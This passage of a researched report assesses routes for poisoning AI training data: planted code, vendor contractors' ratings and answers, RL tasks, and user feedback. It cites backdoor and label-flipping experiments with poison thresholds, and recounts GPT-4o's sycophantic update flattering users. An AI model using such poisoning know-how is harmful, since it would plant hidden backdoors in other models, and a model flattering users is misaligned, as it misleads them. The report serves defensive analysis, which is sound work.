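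In the most relevant recent result, a command that Hu and colleagues planted in web text survived clean post-training in agents with up to 4 billion parameters. The experiment does not show how much code an attacker would have to plant in repositories to get the same effect. Tran and colleagues got a 32-billion-parameter model to write one kind of vulnerable code in up to 95 percent of triggered requests. But their attack relies on people downloading a model that the attacker has fine-tuned and published, rather than on a lab collecting poisoned files.

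### Defences

Defenders can run code to check it, which they can't do with prose. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check what programs do when run, which should expose some of Poison Fountain's broken logic. But a single file from a repository often won't run without the rest of the project and the right versions of other software. Even when it does run, someone has to know the correct result. A project's own tests can help, but whoever plants the code writes those too. Running a program may also fail to reveal that it is malicious, since a program that sends a private key to a thief can run without errors.

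Checking that imported functions exist would have removed a larger share of good code than bad. The checker could not find imports in 3.0 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 10.0 percent of the code in The Stack. About the same share of Python files named something missing from the language's standard library in Poison Fountain's code (3.4 percent) as in real code (3.8 percent). When Zhang and colleagues built a list of known names from half of The Stack and used it to check the other half, the list wrongly flagged 61.5 percent of the genuine names. A more complete list would do better, but it would still not catch a real function used incorrectly.

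Weighting code by a project's history is more promising, because a convincing history takes time to fake. Software Heritage already records how files, changes and projects are connected. An AI developer could give more weight to code that several established contributors had worked on over the years, and less to a new account's first upload. Netcraft says most coding assistants already consider the credibility of the account behind a piece of code, but doesn't explain how. The Solana campaign shows the limits of this approach, because its accounts had plausible histories and real programmers later spread the code. An AI developer would also lose some good work by new or little-known programmers.

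The most practical defence against scams is to check the data against lists of known malicious addresses. A developer can do this automatically before training and repeat it as the lists grow. Developers need more than one list. Chen and colleagues found 1,853 malicious domains in answers to the requests that named no scam address, and 60 percent of those domains were missing from the two lists they had started with. Attackers can also change addresses, and the operators of the fake Solana interface had switched to a nearly identical domain by August 2025.

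Checking addresses again when a model writes code would catch malicious ones that nobody had reported before training. Chen and colleagues knew of no production model that did this. General safety filters are a poor substitute. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4 percent. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check each address reduced the share of its programs that were malicious from 50 to 29 percent.

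Searching a large corpus for known security flaws is also getting easier. Pennino and colleagues indexed the structure of their 52.1 million files, so a search downloads only the files that could match. They adapted 32 published security rules for Python and JavaScript. For the more complex rules, the index typically narrowed the search to 0.3 percent of the code. The method finds only flaws that someone has already written a rule for, and the adapted rules had to leave out some features, including tracking unsafe data through a program.

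### Estimates for this route

The entries for cost, labour and delay are rough judgements. The survival rate applies to files that a developer has already collected.

| | Faulty code in new repositories | Campaign promoting a malicious service |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Almost nothing | Unknown; a domain and a server, plus any accounts or stars the planter buys |
| Labour | Days for a few hundred files, if software writes them | Weeks to months, including time to build up accounts |
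| Chance of inclusion | 93.6% per collected file with StarCoder2's filters; the chance of collection is unknown | Unknown; higher if other programmers copy the code |
| Delay | Several months to years; never for corpora that use only the 2023 archive | Several months to years for training; much sooner through live search or human readers |
| Quality of evidence | Good on one set of filters; none on collection; no model trained on the code | Good that the campaign existed and that models write scam addresses; weaker that they learned them in training |

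## Training data written by contractors and vendors

A contractor writes training data that an AI developer has already ordered, unlike someone who publishes a web page or a code repository. The contractor still has to get hired, get past reviewers and contribute enough data to affect the model.

### What labs buy

Labs get much of this data from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit freelancers, assign them tasks and sell the results. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes such firms as labour middlemen. Scale first used large numbers of people to label text and images, then added better-paid workers with doctorates and nursing degrees. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving Scale because it needed more specialised data, and that it increasingly relied on newer vendors such as Mercor.

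Labs pay professionals to define good work because most professions lack an automatic test of quality. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Others write the ideal answer, or explain how they reached it in the style of a chatbot's written reasoning, and others grade chatbots' answers against a rubric. Teams of lawyers, teachers or bankers also act out the work of an invented company, producing a hundred or more files that another team turns into tasks for a model.

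The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each on average. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). It also wants to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A weakness in one vendor's checks could therefore affect several competing labs.

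Workers rarely know which lab they are working for. Projects have code names, managers refer to the lab only as "the client", and workers who learn its name are forbidden by contract to tell even their colleagues. This secrecy mainly protects the labs' plans, but it also makes it hard for a contractor to target a particular company's model.

### Hiring, checks and pay

One worker in the 凤凰网 feature, a former journalist who uses the pseudonym Katya, found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV. When the job offer came a few weeks later, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

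Other specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), citing The Information, reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. An outsider who gets hired therefore makes money from this route.

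The work is unstable, though. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and the vendor cancelled it a few days later. Nearly every Mercor worker interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up and hired replacements. Someone trying to plant a consistent message over many months might not keep access long enough.

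Time pressure also weakens the checks. All the vendors forbid workers to use AI, because they are selling human expertise, and Mercor's monitoring software is partly meant to enforce this. But one retail specialist, whose time limit had fallen from eight hours per task to three and a half, turned the software off and got help from two chatbots. Employees of the data companies told 凤凰网 that they constantly struggled to remove machine-written work. A vendor that cannot reliably tell whether a person wrote an answer will probably also miss some answers written in bad faith.

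### Spam at Scale AI

Scale's work for Google is the best-documented failure of quality control. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine published in June 2025. They describe "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to employ experts in various fields to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

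A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever" and that nobody verified the degrees clients required. The manager recalled another team assigning 800 spammers to the project at once. Many spammers still got paid, and some returned after Scale caught them. So much of the spam was machine-written that Scale advised supervisors to use software that tries to detect ChatGPT's writing.

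Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before work reached customers. The documents show that bad work entered Scale's system, but not how much of it Google received or used for training. The contributors apparently wanted easy money, and nothing suggests that any of them was trying to change a model.

### Editable documents

Business Insider reported another weakness that same month. Its reporters found 85 public Google Docs, totaling thousands of pages, with material from Scale's projects for Google, Meta and xAI (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Anyone with the link could read them and edit some of them. They included at least seven confidential Google manuals and 700 prompts for an xAI project. Other files listed contractors' private email addresses next to labels such as "high quality"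 and "cheating".

Someone who can edit a project's instructions could influence more of its training data than a single contractor could, because an edit could affect everyone who follows the instructions. A large change would probably confuse workers and draw attention, but a small one, such as a new preference for a certain kind of answer, might not. Business Insider did not report that anyone had tampered with the files. Scale said that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

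### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services. The altered versions were available for about 40 minutes and reached Mercor in that time. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the attackers took about four terabytes of data. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the data included source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the personal details of more than 40,000 people.

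Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach linked to LiteLLM, and a July report said the work had not resumed. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, while Anthropic made no public comment. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside forensic experts, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

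The labs' main worry was that competitors might learn how they train their models. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the attackers could change data as well as copy it, which matters more for planting content. The stolen interviews and identity documents might also help someone pose as an approved worker.

All three cases show weak control over who could contribute to training data or access it, but none shows anyone deliberately planting content.

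### How many ratings an insider would need

Developers traditionally use people's ratings to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. The chatbot then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater who put a trigger in each prompt and always marked the more harmful answer as better. They used about 42,500 of Anthropic's public comparisons and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without poisoning, the reward model scored the safer answer higher about 75 percent of the time. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons (212) lowered this to 44 percent on prompts with the trigger, and accuracy on prompts without it did not change.

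Changing the finished chatbot was much harder, possibly because the rater controls neither the chatbot's answers nor their scores during the last stage of training. At both model sizes, the backdoor worked only when about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. But 3 percent was enough if the backdoor covered a single harmful topic, or if the chatbot went through the training prompts twice, though the effect was weaker in the second case.

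Rando and Tramèr say a rate of 5 percent may be impractical. Even that figure is based on the assumptions that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, that nobody checks the ratings, and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. Anthropic's published method at the time met those conditions, but a developer could avoid the first by having different people write prompts and rate answers.

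Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular newer method, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which much smaller shares were enough: 0.5 percent for a harmful backdoor and 0.3 percent for an attack that only reversed existing ratings. Skipping the reward model may make DPO easier to manipulate, but the experiments also had different aims, so the figures are not directly comparable.

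The effect also seems to level off as the poisoned share grows. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a set of tests from 2024, showed a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of ratings and the change in a model's behaviour. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.5 to 1 percent does about as much as going from 5 to 10 percent. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning more than 5 percent of the comparisons did little further damage to the reward model.

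### Reversed ratings without a trigger

Most raters can't write their own prompts, so reversing ratings is a more realistic test of what a rater could do. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues used DPO to train three models on public ratings, 5 percent of which they had reversed to favour longer answers. They then calculated which reversals were redundant and left those out. The table shows how much longer these models' answers were than those of models trained on the original ratings.

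| Ratings dataset | Model | Longer answers, 5% reversed | Reversals saved | Longer answers, fewer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |

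The savings were larger on the larger dataset because more of its comparisons taught the models the same thing. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, the method saved nothing. Even the most efficient attack reversed about 3.5 percent of the ratings, or 5,600 comparisons, and it lost half its effect.

A real contractor would be less effective than Kusaka and colleagues estimate, because they assume that the attacker can see the whole set of ratings and reverse any of them, while a contractor sees only the tasks a vendor assigns. The estimate is more relevant to someone inside the vendor who can edit the finished data. The harm they tested, longer answers, is also mild and easy to measure, and the experiment doesn't show that reversed ratings could teach a model more dangerous behavior just as easily.

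### Whether a larger dataset protects a model

For simple backdoors in pretraining and fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. Ratings may be different. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of reversals for an attacker who wants to produce a particular model:

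number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

Here g is the pull of the honest ratings away from the attacker's preferred model, ‖g‖ is its size, and β is a setting that scales the effect of each comparison during training. Reversing one rating can cancel at most 2β of the pull. Since g adds up the effects of all the ratings, a larger dataset will usually raise the minimum number of reversals. The paper also cites an earlier proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons, instead of reversing existing ones, must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

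Both results apply to a simplified kind of model and to attackers who want to change a model's behaviour in general. Honest ratings directly oppose that kind of attack, but they oppose a backdoor less directly because they don't contain its trigger. Rando and Tramèr suspect that the share of poisoned data matters for backdoors too, because training twice on a dataset with 3 percent poison worked less well than training once on one with 5 percent. But they used a single dataset, so the number of poisoned comparisons changed along with the share, and the threshold could equally be a fixed number of about 2,100 comparisons. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many honest ratings would help to settle the question.

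### Why one worker has limited influence

In a project with 300 equally productive workers, each supplies about 0.33 percent of the data. Fifteen workers would have to act together to reach Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent. A single worker could supply the 0.3 percent of reversed ratings that *SAFER* cites, but in that attack, the attacker chose which ratings to reverse from the whole dataset.

A vendor can reduce a dishonest worker's influence further by having several people rate the same pair of answers. Suppose that three randomly chosen people rate each pair, the majority wins, and honest raters always agree. One dishonest worker acting alone could never change a result. If a share q of the raters were working together, they would win a majority on this share of the pairs:

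3q² − 2q³

If three people judged each comparison and the majority decided the result, a group making up 5 percent of the raters would control only about 0.7 percent of the results. It would need about 13.5 percent of the raters to control 5 percent of the results. But paying three people for every comparison is expensive, and each comparison in the public dataset that Rando and Tramèr used came from one person.

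Honest raters often disagree, and when they do, a single dishonest vote can decide the result. Many of the pairs they disagree on will be close calls, which probably teach the model less. But disagreement also makes a dishonest rater harder to detect, because an unusual choice may look like a matter of taste. Vendors could look for workers who disagree with their colleagues unusually often, or only on certain subjects. Searching for harmful prompts would not help much with safety ratings, since that data is supposed to contain them.

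Developers can also limit the damage without knowing who is dishonest. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing or downweighting the comparisons that would do the most harm if someone had reversed them. These are the pairs whose two answers differ most in the features the model uses. The method limits how far a given number of reversals can move the model, but it also removes or downweights some of the most informative honest ratings. The guarantee again applies only to simplified models, and the tests on other models used small ones.

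### Example answers

Writing an example answer gives a contractor more direct influence than rating one, because the model learns to imitate the text. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor. A contractor who spent three and a half hours on each answer would write 90 in 315 hours and, at $45 an hour, earn about $14,000.

Few contractors are likely to manage this, because all 90 answers would have to show the same behaviour, end up in the same model's training data and get past reviewers who check them against a rubric. Projects often end within days, and the vendor decides what each person works on. If the answers contained a visible trigger, a reviewer who noticed it twice could find the rest by searching. Subtler aims, such as favouring one company, would be easier to hide, but the research on brand preferences in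 pretraining suggests that honest examples may largely erase their effect.

Reviewers, project managers and engineers at a vendor have access to far more data than any one writer. A lab that checks each writer's work but not the vendor's finished files would miss changes made at the last step. Labs could compare a random sample of those files with the writers' original submissions. They could also split the same kind of work between vendors, so that one compromised vendor provides only part of it.

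### Purchased tasks and graders

Labs also buy graded tasks for reinforcement learning. The grader may be a program or a model that applies a rubric. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that reportedly specialises in simulated software environments where models can practise such tasks.

A model can learn bad behaviour from a flawed grader, even one that contains no bad answers. Suppose a rubric for financial reports gives points for every source cited, whether or not the source supports the claim. A model trained on it would learn to add citations even when they are irrelevant. A saboteur or an honest contractor in a hurry could write such a rubric, and reviewers might not be able to tell whether the flaw was deliberate. Labs can look for such flaws by having experts read the highest-scoring answers.

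In the closest experiment, *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted 200 tasks, about 2 percent of the total, in sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems and left the grader unchanged. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor's trigger was present, the models produced harmful answers 61 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 percent for models trained only on the clean tasks. The backdoored models did about as well as the clean models on ordinary problems and were about as safe when the trigger was absent.

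Guo and colleagues say that 200 planted tasks are enough regardless of the dataset's size, but their largest dataset was less than twice the size of their smallest. That range is too narrow to show what would happen with a million tasks. The planted tasks also contained harmful requests, which don't belong in mathematics problems, so a reviewer or a safety filter might well catch them. The result is stronger evidence about labs that train on unchecked public task collections than about labs that review what they buy.

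Reinforcement learning may also strengthen a backdoor that someone planted earlier. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies models that were poisoned through the example answers they were trained on, then trained further with ordinary reinforcement learning. A lab that checks only its newest tasks could therefore miss the source of the backdoor.

### Estimates for this route

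The entries for labour, inclusion and delay are rough judgements. The estimates assume that the outsider has already been hired.

| | Ratings | Example answers and rubrics | Reinforcement-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Negative, since the vendor pays for the work | Negative; advertised rates run from about $45 to $400 an hour | Negative |
| Labour | About 2,100 to 8,000 comparisons in the main experiments, too many for one person on most projects | Hundreds of hours for 50–90 example answers; perhaps one task for a flawed rubric with a narrow effect | About 200 tasks in one experiment |
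| Chance of inclusion | High for accepted work, but lower if several people rate each pair | High for accepted work; rejection rates are unknown | Unknown; depends on how carefully the lab tests what it buys |
| Delay | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| Quality of evidence | Good on small models and public ratings; little on real projects; no known attack | Good that weak vetting has occurred; fine-tuning tests show the effect but not a contractor planting it | One experiment with planted tasks and an unchanged grader; no known attack |

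## User conversations and ratings

A contractor has to find work with a vendor before contributing to training, but anyone can open a chatbot account, have a conversation and rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. However, users cannot tell whether a particular conversation or rating is ever used in training.

### What companies may train on

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all train on individual customers' conversations unless the customer turns this off. Their terms for business customers are stricter.

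| Company | What it may use | Default for individuals | Accounts with different terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts, answers, images and files from ChatGPT and its other consumer services | On | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and the API: off unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Chats and Claude Code sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans | On | Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the API: not covered |
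| Google | Gemini chats and uploads | On for adults | Work and school accounts: separate terms may apply |
| GitHub | Prompts, suggestions, surrounding code and ratings from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | On | Copilot Business and Enterprise: not covered |

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out of training affects only new conversations. OpenAI also says in a December 2026 help page that it does not train on temporary chats unless the user saves them.

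Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had agreed. It switched to an opt-out system in August 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. A planted chat could therefore be used to train a model years later.

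Google's setting, "Keep activity", was on by default for adults according to a March 2025 notice from the company, and Martisiute (2026), in *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide*, found it still on by default in July 2026. If a user turns it off but then sends feedback about an answer, Google may use the feedback along with the previous 24 hours of chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

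GitHub began training on Copilot users' sessions on 24 April 2026. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but says it will not share it with outside model developers.

### Two kinds of influence

A user's words can enter training as text, and their effect depends on how the lab uses the conversation. If the model trains on the whole exchange, it learns to imitate the assistant's side, including any mistake the user led it into. A lab can also take only the user's prompt, have the model write new answers and score those. Google's reviewers read some chats and suggest better answers, which the company uses to improve its models. These reviewers may correct a false answer before any model learns from it.

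Users can also influence training by approving answers. A user can rate an answer but cannot write it, so someone who wants to promote a false claim must first get the model to state it. Copilot users also show approval without rating anything, because GitHub records which suggestions they accept or change.

Text written by outsiders can also enter training data through someone else's session. Copilot collects code around the user's cursor, whoever wrote it, and ChatGPT users upload files they found elsewhere. No one appears to have measured how much planted content gets in this way.

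### Poisoned prompts

An early experiment, *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), tested what attackers could do by writing prompts, without being able to rate or edit anything. It assumed that a lab collects users' prompts, has its model answer them and scores the answers with a reward model.

The researchers planted 40 prompts in a set of 4,000 (1 percent) and trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on the set, aiming to make it abusive when a prompt mentioned a certain politician. With the more effective of their two sets of planted prompts, the average toxicity score was 0.254 when the name appeared and 0.078 when it did not, a difference of 227 percent. With the other set, the difference was 27 percent. The test prompts were hostile comments from Wikipedia, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would answer a polite question about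 the politician.

Chen and colleagues estimated that two to ten malicious users could supply 1 percent of the prompts. They based this on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose users had contributed about 38 prompts each to a dataset of 4,000 to 20,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a lab trained on a million prompts, 1 percent would be 10,000, which would take about 266 users at the old average. It would take more users if the lab didn't select all of their prompts.

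The reward model was also unusually simple. It was a small hate speech classifier, and the attack relied on abusive answers that it scored as harmless. A lab that scores answers in several ways would probably be harder to fool. The experiment is early evidence that prompts alone can matter, but it is not a reliable estimate of the risk to a current assistant.

### False claims through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks made through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. Much of the earlier research on poisoned feedback assumed that the attacker had access to the whole set of ratings, as *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) points out.

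Most of the tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 200 planted answers with ratings and 1,800 rated answers from a public dataset, which stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses approvals and disapprovals of single answers instead of comparisons between two answers. The planted ratings promoted an invented animal, false financial news or an insecure way of writing code.

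| Planted content | Chosen over the correct answer, before | Chosen over the correct answer, after | Appeared in free answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

The middle columns come from questions with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent. The rise from 5 to 51 percent is a real change, but it left the model only about as likely to answer that the animal existed as that it didn't. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer checking only for lost ability would have seen nothing wrong.

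The last column matters more for people who use chatbots, since they rarely give the model two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked about the invented animal or the news without offering a choice, the model gave its usual answers, even with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, 40 percent of them planted. The false content appeared in 16 percent of free answers only after the researchers planted 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, and an outsider is unlikely to supply half of a large lab's feedback.

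Insecure code was much easier to promote than the invented animal. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both safe and unsafe versions, so the ratings only had to make it produce the unsafe one more often, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned. If so, coding assistants are the more worrying target. Honest programmers who accept unsafe suggestions because the code works could have the same effect.

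The attack seems to be weak at planting false facts in large part because users have limited access. When the researchers wrote the planted examples directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of questions with two answer choices and repeated it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. An ordinary user has to coax the model into making the claim, and the model may learn to repeat it mainly when coaxed in a similar way.

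### Whether ordinary ratings dilute planted ones

For the false news, the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think that ordinary ratings do little to cancel planted ratings because the ordinary ones concern other subjects, much as clean text does little to cancel a backdoor. But this result again comes from questions with only two answers, and the model chose the false headline a third of the time before anyone planted ratings.

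With DPO, which learns from comparisons, the planted claim about the animal appeared in answers to about 11 percent of two-answer questions and in 5 percent of free answers. On the two-answer questions, the effect was several times smaller than with KTO, although the paper calls the two methods' effects comparable.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that a model can learn to prefer an answer without reliably writing it. The paper used DPO to train two models on comparisons between answers, 10 percent of which were poisoned to favor a negative opinion of AI. Both models came to prefer the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, yet often failed to express the opinion when they wrote freely. This may be because DPO only has to make one answer more likely relative to another, which can leave the preferred answer too unlikely for the model to write.

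All these experiments assume that the lab trains on each rating as given. Hillel and colleagues simulated the logs of an attacker's conversations rather than sending ratings to a commercial service. They also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5, would write the planted answers on request, and it did so 43 percent of the time. A user can therefore produce the material to rate, but the test does not show that OpenAI would train on it.

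### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best evidence that ratings can change a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that accidentally made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

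OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It said that ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the flattery worse.

This account was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. Nobody had planted anything. Large numbers of people apparently liked being agreed with, so their ratings favored the same behavior. Someone promoting a single false claim would not have other users' ratings to reinforce their own.

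OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. It had tested the update on a small group of users, and the results, including their ratings, looked good. But user ratings had helped cause the sycophancy, so they were poorly suited to detecting it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since said it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release.

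Users may also reward faults other than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that people gave favourable thumbs ratings to conversations with Claude even when the conversations risked undermining the users' own judgement or control, and warned that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and the study could not show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

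Users have also corrupted a chatbot on purpose. Microsoft shut down Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). OpenAI trains and tests ChatGPT's updates separately before releasing them, which gives it time to catch such a problem, but it can still miss one, as it did with GPT-4o.

### What stands in the way

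The volume of conversations is probably the largest obstacle. A lab with hundreds of millions of users can train on a tiny sample of what they write. If it used one rated conversation in a thousand, an outsider would have to plant 200,000 on average to get 200 into training. None of the four companies publishes its sampling rate. The rate may also vary by subject, since a lab that wants better medical or coding answers has reason to select more of those conversations.

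A lab can also limit how much data it uses from each account. With a limit of five ratings, someone who submitted 200 would have no more influence than someone who submitted five. OpenAI and GitHub don't mention such a limit in their descriptions of how they use conversations, though they would have good reason to keep one private. Someone could get around a simple limit by opening more accounts, so a lab would also need to look for accounts that behave alike.

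Privacy protections can make it harder to detect one person planting content through many conversations. Google separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. A reviewer who sees one odd conversation therefore cannot tell whether the same person had fifty more like it, so Google would have to look for such patterns before removing the account details.

The conversation filters that companies describe also mostly concern privacy. Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data, and OpenAI tries to reduce personal information. A false claim about an invented animal contains neither kind of data. Labs may also apply the general filters they use on other training data. More specifically, they could check for many approvals of the same unusual claim, because ordinary users seldom praise one obscure statement hundreds of times.

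A reward model trained on many people's ratings should learn the preferences they share, so one person's odd preference will usually have little effect. But on a topic that nobody else asks about, there may be no honest ratings to outweigh the planted ones. Even then, the preference has to carry over from the reward model to the chatbot, which was the harder step in Rando and Tramèr's experiment with a dishonest rater.

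Finally, a lab doesn't have to train on ratings. When businesses choose to share data, OpenAI may use it to study usage, measure quality or plan evaluations, as well as for training. It also uses consumers' ratings to compare versions of a model before release. A planted rating used this way would be one of many that influence which version is released, and the model would learn nothing from it about the planter's claim.

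### Estimates for this route

The entries for cost, labour and delay are rough judgements. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so new feedback could in principle affect a model within a few months.

| | Text of conversations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Labour | Hours to write 40 prompts, the number planted in the main experiment; far more if the lab samples lightly | Days for 100–200 ratings, enough to change two-answer tests; thousands for false facts in free answers |
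| Chance of inclusion | Unknown; probably very low per conversation, and close to zero on accounts excluded from training | Unknown; the lab may use ratings only for analysis |
| Delay | Weeks to years | Weeks to years |
| Quality of evidence | Weak; experiments on small models with a simple reward model, and no known attack on a current assistant's training | Good that ordinary users' ratings helped to change GPT-4o; experiments on planted ratings used small models and no real feedback system |

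## What labs disclose about controls on their data

Researchers could measure how much planted text gets through the filters used to build open corpora such as Dolma 3 and FineWeb because the builders had published how those filters work. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their filters only in outline, so outsiders have to piece together the controls from the documents that accompany new models, risk reports and the disclosures that two laws require.

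### The published controls

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one of the longer accounts of a lab's data controls. EU law requires the form, which is dated the day before the model's European release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains a shorter account. A system card is a lab's report on the tests it ran before a release. Anthropic gives more detail about its checks in a February 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table combines the two Anthropic documents. "Not stated" means the information is missing from their passages on data, contractors and poisoning, or from the whole of OpenAI's form.

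| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Common Crawl and other public datasets, its own crawl, partners' archives, private datasets, users' conversations, vendors' work, synthetic data | Public web pages, public and private datasets, synthetic data |
| Crawler rules | GPTBot is designed to follow robots.txt and not to get around paywalls or CAPTCHAs or open password-protected pages | ClaudeBot follows robots.txt and does not open pages that need a password, sign-in or CAPTCHA |
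| Duplicate and quality filters | Uses both; methods and removal rates not stated | Deduplication and "classification"; methods and removal rates not stated |
| Safety filters | Filters for safety and illegal content, which may include keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers | Automatic filters on "much, but not all" data and regular manual spot checks; some details redacted |
| Checks on sources | A US government list of piracy sites; checks on reliability not stated | "Due diligence", not explained |
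| Contractor vetting | Not stated | Standards for pay and working conditions on data platforms; vetting of workers not stated |
| Tests for poisoning or backdoors | Not stated | Discusses both risks; detection rates not stated |

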